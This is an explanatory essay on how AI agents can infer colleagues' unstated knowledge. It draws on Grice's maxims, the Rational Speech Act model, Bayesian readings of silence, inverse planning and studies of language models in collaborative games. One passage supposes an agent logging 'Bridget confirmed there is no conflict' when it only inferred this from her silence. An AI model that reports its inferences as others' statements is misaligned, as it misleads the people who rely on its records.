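Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PingEval*, tested whether language models use conversation to bring private information together. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built five games for two players, both of them language models:

- **Chess:** each player sees one position from the same game, and they decide which came earlier.
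- **COVR:** each player sees one photograph, and they answer a question about the pair.
- **MD3:** one player describes a photograph, and the other picks it out of six or says that none matches.
- **Tangram:** the same task with four geometric shapes.
- **Name-game:** each player has a list of 9, 16 or 25 people with five attributes each, and they look for the one person on both lists.

Eisenstein and colleagues let each player send a total of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), spread over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns, counting both players' turns. With two turns, one player sent up to 128 tokens and the other had to answer at once. With sixteen, each player had eight turns of up to 16 tokens.

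More turns should never make the result worse, because the first player could cut its long message into eight pieces and the second could reply "go on" until the end, which would give the same result as two turns. If the second player asks good questions instead, the result should be better.

Eisenstein and colleagues make this precise with levels of interactivity. Let X₁ and X₂ be what the two players see, and limit every message to n tokens. A game is level-1 interactive if player 2 can send a message f₂(X₂) after which player 1 scores above some threshold c on average. It is level-2 interactive if player 1 can first send f₁(X₁) and then score above c on average after the reply f₂(X₂, f₁(X₁)). For example, player 1 may have to judge whether her picture contains more beads than her partner's. She asks "how many beads?", and the reply "three" is enough. A partner who had not heard the question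 would have to guess which details mattered. Every game solvable at one level is also solvable at the next, because the players can ignore the extra message.

The main tests covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4o and two smaller open models, with 1,000 examples of each game. The Gemini models played both with and without "thinking", private reasoning that did not count towards the token limit. Accuracy usually stayed flat or fell as the number of turns rose, and it fell for every model in the two games about picking out an image.

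On COVR, Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking fell from 61.5% at two turns to 58.8% at sixteen. Without thinking, it rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. With 1,000 games per setting, the 2.7-point drop could easily be chance, but the 6.1-point rise probably is not. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that thinking and dialogue may partly serve the same purpose, so a model that has already reasoned privately gains less from talking.

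Accuracy rose substantially only in the name-game, because players mostly named one person per turn until they got lucky. In one successful game, a player happened to mention an Isabella in the last exchange, and its partner declared a match without checking all her attributes. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the models with a simple program that proposes a random record each turn, without repeats. At sixteen turns, the program beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking.

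In the image games, the players' main problem was stopping too early. On MD3, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of the sixteen allowed turns on average, so the guesser often answered after a few short phrases, though the prompts had told guessers that asking for more information was better than guessing wrongly.

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for explanations in the transcripts and rejected two: sycophancy, or agreeing too readily, and low information density. In eight-turn chess games, a player sometimes suggested an answer before committing to it. When the partner accepted, the answer was right 90.0% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 95.0% for Pro, compared with 83.4% and 91.4% over all games, so partners were not simply giving in. The models did show sycophancy in their style, for example by apologising for a statement and then repeating it, but this had no clear link to success.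 They also put more content words into their messages than people did, and denser dialogues were not more successful. A lack of focus on the goal remains a possible explanation, though thinking made dialogues less coherent while improving results in some games.

People playing a version of MD3 in an earlier study succeeded 86–91% of the time, more often than any of the models. The comparison is rough because the conditions differed. The people had a harder task in that they chose among more images, with twelve distractors. But "no match" was not an option for them, they spoke aloud, and they had no limit on words or turns, only five minutes to solve as many examples as they could. Together, the players used about 60 words per example. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that people also communicate more efficiently, but this is less certain, because the models' limit is measured in tokens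 (pieces of words, roughly 1.3 to a word) and most models used fewer than 50 tokens per player.

The games were easier for the models than office work in one respect, because the instructions told each player that its partner could see something it could not. Bridget's agent gets no such notice, but it also isn't limited to 16 tokens at a time. Eisenstein and colleagues also ran a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found similar trends, although it did improve at chess with more turns when the total allowance also grew. They did not test the strongest models of December 2026.

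### People solving puzzles with a model

Poelitz and colleagues studied grounding between people and a model directly. They recruited 40 people online, and each worked with GPT-4.1 on a practice puzzle and then four more. One partner, the Helper, saw a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, had 24 pieces, many of them similar, and had to recreate the pattern from typed instructions. Half of the people were Helpers and half were Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received snapshots of the Worker's progress. The same four pieces appeared in every puzzle in a new arrangement, so a pair that built common ground should have needed fewer words and made fewer mistakes in later puzzles.

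Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress, as earlier studies of human pairs would predict, but they did not get more accurate over the four puzzles. Human Helpers who could see the board did use fewer words over time, with one writing just "spiral in top left". GPT-4.1, as Helper, kept describing pieces in full, for instance as the pink piece with a spiral pattern, long after a shorter name would have been enough.

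People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. When GPT-4.1 was the Worker, it referred to pieces by the ID numbers it needed to move them. Some people began to do the same, writing things like "put ID0 on 0,0", even though they then had to remember the numbers or look them up. Poelitz and colleagues found little sign that the model picked up people's vocabulary in return.

Pairs without a shared view checked their understanding less often than pairs with one, even though they had more reason to, given what the Helper could not see. In one conversation, a person asked whether the last move was right. GPT-4.1, as Helper, replied that it could not see the board and went on to the next step without asking what was on it. In another, a person told the model to rotate a piece and had to give the same correction in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues treat this as forgetting, though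 the new pattern might have needed a different rotation. They suspect that people stopped seeking clarification because the model did nothing useful in response. If that is right, what people leave unsaid depends partly on how an agent has responded to them before, and people will correct an agent less often if it ignores their corrections.

The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and it tested one model, now old, with one set of prompts. It included no human pairs, so the comparison with them relies on published studies, many of which used speech. A language model, GPT-5.2, also labelled which messages were clarifications and repairs. The finding that shared views help is fairly secure, but the explanation of why people checked less without them is much more tentative.

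For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners at large technology organisations and heard similar frustrations. They propose distinguishing kinds of collaboration by who does the repairs when something goes wrong. In what they call weak collaboration, the exchange looks like teamwork, but the person has to discover what the model misunderstood, supply the missing assumptions and redirect it. In grounded collaboration, the system helps to make those assumptions explicit. Some teams tried to achieve this by giving the model narrower tasks, having it restate its assumptions and the state of the work, or making its changes easy to undo. The interviews show what practitioners think helps, but the study did not measure whether any of these methods reduced errors.

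## What words and silence reveal

Common ground explains part of what Bridget leaves out of a message. An agent can learn more by considering why she said one thing rather than another. If it asks her which finance tables are free on Friday night and she answers "some of them", it will conclude that others are in use, although she has not said so. Paul Grice, whose lectures gave common ground its name, explained how listeners reach such conclusions. His account also helps decide how much to read into a colleague's silence.

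### Grice's maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that conversation is usually a joint effort. The people taking part recognise some common purpose, and each expects the others to contribute what that purpose requires at that stage. He called this the cooperative principle and filed more specific maxims under four headings:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
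- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly.

Similar expectations apply outside talk. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it, which the listener works out by assuming that the speaker is cooperative. In one of Grice's examples, a man standing by his car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but his remark would be irrelevant if he thought it was shut. The driver can therefore conclude that the passer-by thinks it is open, or at least that it may be. The passer-by can foresee this reasoning and does nothing to prevent it. A speaker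 can also cancel an implicature without contradicting himself. For example, "some of the tables are free" implies that not all of them are, but the speaker can add "in fact all of them are".

Two of Grice's other examples involve people who say less than the listener needs. In the first, A and B are planning a trip through France. A wants to visit a friend there and asks B where the friend lives. B replies "somewhere in the South of France". B has no reason to hold back, so A concludes that B does not know which town it is. In the second, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher praises the pupil's English and regular attendance but says nothing else. The teacher must know more than that, and he would not have written at all unless he wanted to help, so the reader concludes that he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

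Both speakers say less than the maxim of Quantity requires, but one seems ignorant and the other seems to be withholding something. The listener can tell them apart only by knowing what each was in a position to know. Bridget sets the payroll schedule, so if she is vague about Friday, the agent should suspect she has a reason for leaving out the details.

### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice did not specify how confident a listener should be in an implicature. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model quantifies that confidence. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, illustrate the model with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. One is the speaker's friend, and the speaker can say only "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". When she says "my friend has glasses", people tend to think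 she means the face with only glasses, although the sentence is true of two faces.

In this model, w is a possible state of the world (here, which face is the friend), u is what the speaker says, P(w) is how likely the listener thought w was beforehand, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The model has three parts.

**A literal listener** believes that u is true and infers nothing further:

P_Lit(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) × P(w)

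Here ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if u is true in w and 0 otherwise. If all three faces were equally likely at first, "glasses" leaves two of them with probability 1/2 each, while "hat" leaves one with probability 1.

**A speaker** prefers words that would lead this literal listener to the truth:

P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × U(u, w)), where U(u, w) = log P_Lit(w | u)

The number α measures how reliably she picks the best option. When α is 1, she chooses each sentence in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would give to the right face after hearing it. If her friend has both a hat and glasses, "hat" scores 1 and "glasses" scores 1/2, so she says "hat" two thirds of the time. If her friend has only glasses, she always says "glasses".

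**A pragmatic listener** works backwards from what this speaker said:

P_L(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) × P(w)

When the listener hears "glasses", he considers how likely the speaker was to say it for each face. She would certainly have said it for the face with only glasses, but only a third of the time for the face with both glasses and a hat. He therefore gives the first face a probability of 3/4 and the second 1/4. He has learned from her not saying "hat", since she would probably have said it if she had meant the face with both.

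The result depends heavily on what else she could have said. Suppose she could also have said "glasses but no hat". With α still at 1, a speaker whose friend has only glasses would now say this two thirds of the time and just "glasses" one third of the time. The other speaker also says "glasses" one third of the time, so the word no longer favors either face, and each has a probability of 1/2. An agent reading Bridget's entry on an approval form therefore needs to know what the form allowed her to enter.

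*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that the literal listener has no clear place in Grice's scheme. Grice's speakers expect their listeners to infer more than the literal meaning, so a speaker who plans for an audience that takes every word literally is naive. Goodman and Frank include the literal listener to give the reasoning a starting point and to bring the ordinary meanings of words into the calculation. They also stress that RSA describes what listeners assume about speakers. Actual speakers may be egocentric, hurried or mistaken, as Keysar's experiments suggested, and a listener who assumes otherwise will read too much into their choice of words.

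### What the speaker has seen

"Some" suggests "not all" only if the speaker could know about all. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) tested whether listeners allow for this. Fifty people read short stories online. In one, Laura's company receives three letters of a kind that almost always contain cheques. Laura says on the phone that she has looked at one, two or all three, depending on the version, and that some of the letters have cheques inside. Participants then divided $100 among the possible answers to how many of the three contained cheques.

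Suppose Laura has opened all three letters and found three cheques. A literal listener who heard "all" would know exactly how many there are, while one who heard "some" would think one, two and three equally likely. RSA with α at 1 therefore predicts that she would say "all" three quarters of the time, so hearing "some" makes three less likely. If she has opened only two letters and found two cheques, "all" might be false, and a speaker in the model never risks a false statement, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. She will say "some" whatever is in the third letter, so a listener can learn nothing about that letter from her not saying "all".

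Participants reasoned in much this way. When Laura had opened every letter, they bet far less on three cheques than on two, but this difference disappeared when she had opened only one or two letters. In a second experiment with another 50 people, Laura gave a number instead of saying "some". If she had looked at two letters and said that one had a cheque, participants bet more on a total of one than on three, but not more on one than on two. This is sensible because one of the letters she opened apparently had no cheque, and the unopened letter could still contain one.

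Some participants thought Laura might know more than she could have learned from the letters she said she had opened. When she said she had opened two, participants still bet an average of about $35 out of $100 that she knew the exact number for all three. Goodman and Stuhlmüller first excluded the answers of people who judged her knowledge in unexpected ways. They then extended the model to account for each person's judgement, and its predictions for the full data correlated at 0.95 with the average bets.

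Participants read in the stories how many letters Laura had opened, but an agent seldom knows how much a collaborator has seen. If Bridget writes that some of the tables are free on Friday, the agent has to find out whether she checked all of them or only her own. Its record of who has had access to which information is useful for this, even when the question is about the tables, not Bridget.

### The argument from silence

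Silence is harder to interpret than "some". Suppose the agent posts its plan to migrate on Friday night, and Bridget replies "thanks" without mentioning any conflict. The agent might reason as follows:

1. If Bridget knew of a conflict, she would have seen that it mattered to the plan.
2. If she had seen that it mattered, she would have said so.
3. She had the chance to say so.
4. She said nothing about a conflict.
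5. So she does not know of one.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each of them can be false.

The first premise is false if Bridget has not heard about the table locks. It is probably true if the agent's message listed the tables and the hours they would be locked, but doubtful if the message said only "migration, Friday night".

People also keep quiet about things they know to be relevant. Grice notes that a speaker can opt out, for instance by saying "my lips are sealed", and Bridget may opt out without announcing it. She may also face what he calls a clash between maxims. If she has heard a rumour that payroll is moving to Friday this month, under the maxim of Quantity she should mention it, but under the maxim of Quality she should wait until she has better evidence. Groups also tend not to mention facts that only one member knows.

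Whether she had the chance to mention payroll depends partly on what the agent asked. Under the cooperative principle, speakers are expected to contribute what the exchange requires at that stage. If the agent asked whether ten o'clock or eleven would be better, "eleven" is a complete answer, and mentioning payroll would have meant changing the subject. Her "thanks" shows that she saw the message, but she may have stopped reading after the first line.

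An agent that finds no warning about payroll in the messages it can read cannot conclude that a team member never gave one. She may have told the project manager in a thread the agent cannot open, or she may have said it indirectly. Most colleagues would take "Friday? Brave of you" as a warning, but a search of her messages for the word "payroll" would miss it.

Even if all the premises hold, the agent can conclude only that Bridget does not know of a conflict. To conclude that there is none, it must also assume that she would know if there were one. That assumption is reasonable for payroll, which she schedules herself, but much less so for the nightly backup, which another team runs.

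Learning something from a silence is also different from being told it. In Grice's account, a speaker who conveys something intends the listener to think it, or is at least willing to let them think it. If payroll never crossed Bridget's mind, she conveyed nothing about it. An agent that writes "Bridget confirmed there is no conflict" in the migration ticket presents its own inference as her statement, and the next person to read the ticket will trust the inference more than they should.

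### How much a silence should count

These objections weaken the evidence without making it worthless, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let C mean that there is a conflict on Friday and Bridget knows about it. Suppose the agent gives C a probability of 0.3 before it posts the plan. Write s for the probability that she would stay silent if C were true. If C is false, she has no conflict to report, so her silence is certain. Then:

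P(C | silence) = 0.3s / (0.3s + 0.7)

If s, the probability that Bridget would stay silent about a conflict she knows of, is 20%, her silence lowers the probability that she knows of one from 0.3 to 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08. If s is 60%, the probability falls only to 0.18/0.88, or about 0.20. If she would never mention a conflict, it stays at 0.3. The agent observes the same silence in each case, so nearly all the difficulty is in estimating s.

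The argument's premises help us estimate s. For Bridget to speak up, she must see that the conflict matters, be willing to mention it and have the chance. If each of these holds 93% of the time, given the ones before it, she speaks up about 80% of the time and s is 0.2. If each holds 74% of the time, she speaks up about 40% of the time and s is 0.6. Her silence can therefore be rather weak evidence even when each premise seems fairly safe.

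RSA can also supply a value for s if we treat silence as an utterance that is true in every state and takes no effort. A literal listener who hears nothing keeps his prior probability of 0.3 that there is a conflict, while one who is told of the conflict moves to 1. With α at 1, a speaker who knows of a conflict stays silent with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 1), or about 23%. Goodman and Frank describe versions of the model in which some utterances take effort. If writing the message takes Bridget 1.6 units of effort, on the same logarithmic scale as U, her chance of staying silent rises to about 60%. So in this model, her silence can be reassuring or nearly uninformative depending only on how busy she is.

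The calculation so far leaves out conflicts that Bridget doesn't know about. Suppose the initial probability of such a conflict was 0.05, included in the 0.7. Her silence is not evidence against these conflicts, and with s at 0.2 their probability rises slightly, to about 0.07. The total risk of a conflict is then about 0.14, not 0.08.

If the agent posts the plan again, a second silence from Bridget would probably be weaker evidence than the first, because the two are unlikely to be independent. If she said nothing the first time because she did not know about the locks, she will say nothing the second time for the same reason. If the silences were independent and she stayed silent 60% of the time on each occasion, the second would lower the probability of a known conflict from 0.20 to 0.13. A new message that names the payroll tables is more informative than a reminder because it changes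 s. Whether the remaining risk justifies a direct question depends on the downsides of asking.

### When silence is bad news

Bridget's silence is mildly reassuring because she would probably mention a problem. Economists have studied the opposite case, in which the silent party would mention good news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a seller's silence about quality can reveal that the quality is poor.

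Suppose restaurants have hygiene scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each can display either its true score or nothing. If nobody displayed a score, customers would expect the average, 3. Restaurants with a 4 or a 5 therefore gain by displaying theirs. Customers then know that a restaurant displaying nothing has a 1, 2 or 3, so they expect 2, and restaurants with a 3 gain by displaying. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so restaurants with a 2 display as well. Customers can then infer that a restaurant displaying nothing has a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

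This argument holds only if the restaurant knows its score, can prove it at little or no cost, and cannot display a false one. Customers must know that the restaurant knows its score, and everyone must agree that a higher score is better. Customers must also work through the whole argument, and restaurants must expect them to.

Customers may not treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure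 concludes that policymakers should help customers to understand silence.

An agent whose job ends on Friday night may not get the feedback it needs. If it never hears that payroll failed, it cannot learn that it trusted Bridget's silence too much.

With both the colleague and the restaurant, the listener has to ask who would have spoken. Suppose the company also employs a contractor who gets paid once the migration goes live. He was due to rehearse it on a copy of the database but has sent no results. If the rehearsal had gone well, he would probably have said so, and the agent should take his silence as a sign that it went badly or never happened. The agent can't interpret every silence the same way, because assuming consent would lead it to misread the contractor and assuming concealment would lead it to misread Bridget.

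### Completing an instruction

Language models can often work out what an incomplete instruction means when the missing detail is in view. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested this in *Theory of Mind in Action*, using a grid world with locked doors, coloured keys and gems. A simulated person walks partway to the gem she wants and gives the agent an instruction. In one example, she stops beside a red door and asks for the red key. The gem she seems to want is behind the red door and then a yellow one, so a helpful agent brings both keys.

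Saad and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios. Eight had clear instructions, six had incomplete ones, which break the maxim of Quantity, and six had ambiguous ones, which break the maxim of Manner. They tested each model with a basic prompt containing two solved problems and, separately, with a fuller prompt containing seven worked examples of the reasoning and extra rules, including one to apply theory of mind to infer which gem the principal wanted. Fifty-two students played the agent in ten scenarios each, with the same information as the basic prompt. The figures below show how often the models and students identified the principal's goal.

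| | Basic prompt | Fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | not tested |

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can perform about as well as people, but this holds only with the fuller prompt. When given only the information the students had, both models did worse, though for DeepSeek-R1 the difference just missed statistical significance. Each scenario is worth five percentage points, so GPT-4o's lead over the students is one scenario.

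The models were poor at telling when an instruction needed completing. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o labelled all 20 instructions unclear, including the eight clear ones. With the fuller prompt, it still labelled 17 unclear. In *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (2025), the agent checks each instruction against the maxims and infers what the person meant if it finds a violation, such as an instruction that mentions one blue key when the task needs two. A check that nearly always finds a violation would not help such an agent decide when to take an instruction literally.

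These agents could see the whole grid, including the yellow door, so the principal knew nothing about it that they could not see. They had to infer only what she wanted. Bridget's agent can likewise infer from her wording which tables she means by "ours". It cannot find the payroll run that way, because the run, unlike the yellow door, is not in its view.

### Three directors and a builder

*Flout at Your Own Risk*, published in July 2026 by Hannah VanderHoeven, Abhijnan Nath and Nikhil Krishnaswamy, describes a team in which each member actually holds separate facts. Three directors each see one side of a target structure made of coloured blocks, three layers high on a three-by-three base. A builder sees none of these views and has to build the structure from what the directors say. Everyone can see the board. In each turn, the directors give instructions and the builder acts on one of them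 or asks for clarification. All the players were language models.

VanderHoeven and colleagues define when an instruction is fully actionable, using the gap described earlier between what a director privately knows, φ(d), and what already holds on the board, φ(w). Let φ(u) be everything that follows from the instruction u. The instruction must meet two conditions:

1. Everything in φ(u) is true according to the director's view, and at least some of it is not yet true on the board.
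2. |φ(u) ∩ φ(d)| / |φ(u) ∪ (φ(d) \ φ(w))| = 1, where the bars mean "the number of facts in".

The fraction falls below 1 if the instruction includes anything the director's view does not support, or omits anything in her view that the board still lacks. They prove that an instruction is fully actionable exactly when it satisfies all four of Grice's maxims. A false or redundant instruction fails the first condition, and a padded, incomplete or ambiguous one fails the second. They therefore expected failures of Quality and Relation to produce moves that could not succeed, and failures of Quantity and Manner to produce legal but often wrong moves.

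The standard is stricter than Grice's, which asks only for as much information as the current stage requires. Suppose four facts about a director's wall are still missing from the board, and she correctly describes one block, which supplies one of them. She has supplied only 1/4 of the missing facts, although the builder can act on what she said and a person giving building instructions would normally describe one block at a time.

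The theorem also separates the maxims less sharply than it appears to, because padding, as defined here, means including something that is not in φ(d), which already breaks the first condition. The theorem is useful mainly for stating precisely what perfect instructions would contain. Evidence about which failures do harm has to come from the games.

Each game lasted 20 turns, and GPT-4.1-mini played every role. Some boards started empty and others partly built, so the results below show how much of the structure the team completed beyond its starting position, in percentage points.

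| Condition | Gain in completion |
|---|---|
| Single builder who sees all three views | 62.4 |
| Team in which everyone sees all three views | 10.1 |
| Private views, ordinary prompt, exploration tool | 5.8 |
| Private views, pragmatic prompt, exploration tool | 8.7 |
| Private views, ordinary prompt, no tool | 1.4 |
| Private views, pragmatic prompt, no tool | −0.1 |

In the pragmatic prompt, the builder was told to consider which director had been most informative and whether anything the directors said was misleading, irrelevant or unclear. The exploration tool interpreted each instruction separately and estimated how much the structure would progress if the builder followed it.

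By far the largest drop comes when the models have to instruct one another, even with nothing hidden. But the single builder also received three legal moves each turn, drawn from the real target, which explains part of the drop. Hiding the views appears to lower the team's score by about four more points, but the average for the fully informed team is uncertain by about that much.

The pragmatic prompt helped only when combined with the tool, and the improvement was barely statistically significant. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini in the director role, the gain from the tool was 7.9 points with the ordinary prompt and 8.4 with the pragmatic one, a difference that could easily be chance. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-mini already gives instructions that a literal listener can follow. The tool helped more than the prompt, but an office agent has nothing comparable, because no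 program can score each reading of Bridget's message by how far it would advance a migration that avoids conflicts nobody has recorded.

Both models are small. GPT-5.6-Luna, a later small model, gained only 12.8 points in the fully informed team. The study did not include the strongest models of December 2026.

VanderHoeven and colleagues rank violations of Quality as the most harmful, followed by Relation, Quantity and Manner. They use "flouting" for any failure to meet a maxim, whereas Grice reserved it for blatant failures that the listener is meant to notice. Moves succeeded more often when directors got the colour, size and layer of a block right. Directors violated Relation when they kept giving instructions about their own wall after it was complete. If the builder followed those instructions, its success rate fell from 73% to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 82% to 65% for GPT-5.4-mini.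 Giving two instructions at once, which breaks Manner, made almost no difference.

This ranking orders the effects by statistical significance, not by how much harm they did. It is least informative about Quantity, the maxim that matters most for unspoken knowledge, because Quantity was measured mainly by message length. Length can reveal padding but is a poor guide to omission, since a long message can still leave out the one block the builder needs to hear about.

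Recordings of people doing the same task show how they deal with omissions. In one, a director described a block only as "the long", and the directors disagreed about whether something was yellow or green. The builder asked at least seven questions in half a minute, and another director supplied the missing colour before any block was removed. Builders in the models' games could also ask for clarification, but VanderHoeven and colleagues counted each request as a failed move when calculating failure rates.

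## What a teammate's actions and past choices reveal

Bridget's actions may show what she knows even if her messages do not. If she has moved two of her own jobs off Friday night, an agent that can read the job scheduler has reason to wonder why before anyone mentions payroll. Inverse planning is a method for drawing such conclusions, in which an observer infers which beliefs and goals would make a person's actions sensible. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people understand each other.

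### Working backwards from an action

The observer needs a model of how people choose. A common one is the softmax rule, which gives the probability that a person with beliefs b and goals g takes action a:

P(a | b, g) = exp(β × U(a, b, g)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′, b, g))

U(a, b, g) is how good the action looks to her once she has allowed for the effort, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to her. The speaker in the Rational Speech Act model chooses words by the same rule, with α in place of β as the measure of reliability. If β is 0 the person chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost never makes a mistake. The observer then inverts the model with Bayes' rule:

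P(b, g | a) ∝ P(a | b, g) × P(b, g)

Suppose Bridget walks past the nearer of two meeting rooms and heads for the far one. Beforehand, the observer thought there was a 0.2 chance that she knew someone had booked the near room. If she knows this, the far room is better for her by 2.2 units, so with β at 1 she passes the near room with probability 0.9. If she doesn't know, the near room looks better by 2.2 units because it saves her a walk, and she passes it with probability 0.1. The probability that she knows is now:

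0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Bridget can know of a booking only if there is one, so the chance that someone has booked the near room is at least 0.69, even though she has said nothing and the observer has not looked at the bookings.

The result depends on how carefully the observer thinks Bridget chooses. Halving β changes the two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25 and lowers the result to 0.43, while doubling β raises it to 0.95.

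The inference also depends on which explanations the observer considers. Bridget may prefer the far room, perhaps because it has a better screen. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance of this, whether or not she knows about the booking, and that she passes the near room with probability 0.9 if either explanation holds and 0.1 if neither does. The probability that she knows about the booking is then only 0.40, and the probability that she prefers the far room is 0.60. The observer cannot tell from a single walk down the corridor whether a belief or a preference led her past the near room, because either could explain it.

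Her past choices can help the observer tell whether she prefers the far room or knows about the booking. If she has nearly always used the near room when it was free, the observer might put the chance that she prefers the far one at 0.05, which raises the probability that she knows about the booking to 0.62. An office agent will see calendars more often than people walking down corridors, but it can reason in the same way about a free slot that Bridget declined.

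### Reading beliefs and desires together

People seem to infer what someone wants and what he believes together. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a student looking for lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck from his office. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, which was not there.

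Baker and colleagues' model works through the episode in order, calculating what the student could see from each position, how this should change his beliefs, and what he would then do under the softmax rule, given a small penalty for every step. It then applies Bayes' rule to get probabilities for his beliefs and desires. Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings of what the student wanted and at 0.78 with their ratings of what he had believed.

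They also tested a simpler model in which the student always knows where every truck is. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. Leaving out false beliefs made the model's inferences about his desires worse too, because it could not explain why anyone would walk round a building to look for a truck that wasn't there. A rule of thumb based only on the direction of movement matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model, but it did worse on desires (0.62).

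In a second experiment, viewers had to work out what only the person in the animation could see. They knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed, but they didn't know where any cart was. In one animation, he could see the north spot from the start, walked until he could see the west spot, and then returned to the north one. Viewers concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan one in the west, presumably closed, which left the Colombian cart in the east. The model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with theirs over 19 such scenarios.

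This is close to what Bridget's agent needs, because the viewers inferred private information from behaviour. However, they had a large advantage because the experimenters had told them exactly what the person wanted and listed everything he might find. The correlations measure agreement between the model and human observers, so they do not show how often either would be right about a real person looking for lunch.

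### Combining actions with an unclear instruction

Colleagues usually speak to an agent as well as act. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that uses both words and actions. In one of its problems, a person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many, but the plates suggest three of each.

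CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal and a plan for how she and the assistant will reach it. It also assumes that she carries out her part and, when she speaks, mentions a few important steps of the plan. For each possible goal, the system calculates how likely her actions would be under the softmax rule, and a language model estimates how likely her words would be as a summary of the plan. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives the probability of each goal. The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that remain possible. If she asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it may choose the one that gives access to two of the gems she might want.

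The main test used 30 puzzles in a grid world with doors, keys and four gems. Saad and colleagues later gave puzzles of this kind to language models. One hundred people judged the same 30 puzzles. The table shows the average probability given to the gem the person wanted, the share of the chosen help that was right (precision), and the share of the right help that was chosen (recall).

| | True goal | Precision | Recall |
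|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Human judges | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| CLIPS using only the instruction | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS using only the actions | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25, so the actions were almost useless by themselves. They helped by making the instruction clearer. GPT-4V's poor result is weak evidence about current models, because it was an early model that could take images as input and it received only the last frame of each animation that the human judges watched.

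Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out a mistake that any assistant reasoning this way could make. The plan it attributes to the person includes steps for the assistant itself. If it treats its own inaction so far as evidence, it will conclude that the person's goal must be one she needs no help with. CLIPS therefore updates its beliefs only on what the person does. An office agent could make the same mistake by taking its own failure to arrange a backup as a sign that Bridget's plan did not call for one.

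CLIPS works by listing every goal, plan and command the person might have in mind, which is practical for four gems or a dozen household chores but not for an office. It also cannot ask questions, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest this as a next step. And it can infer only goals on its list, so if the list left out a payroll run, CLIPS could not infer that goal from Bridget's behaviour, however strong the evidence.

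### When the person has a reason to teach

CLIPS solves a version of the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ. Both know how likely each value of θ was at the start, and both see the state and each other's actions.

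Since the robot's reward is the human's reward, it does best by finding out what she wants, and she does best by helping it find out. Ordinary inverse planning doesn't account for her help, because it treats her as if she were acting unobserved.

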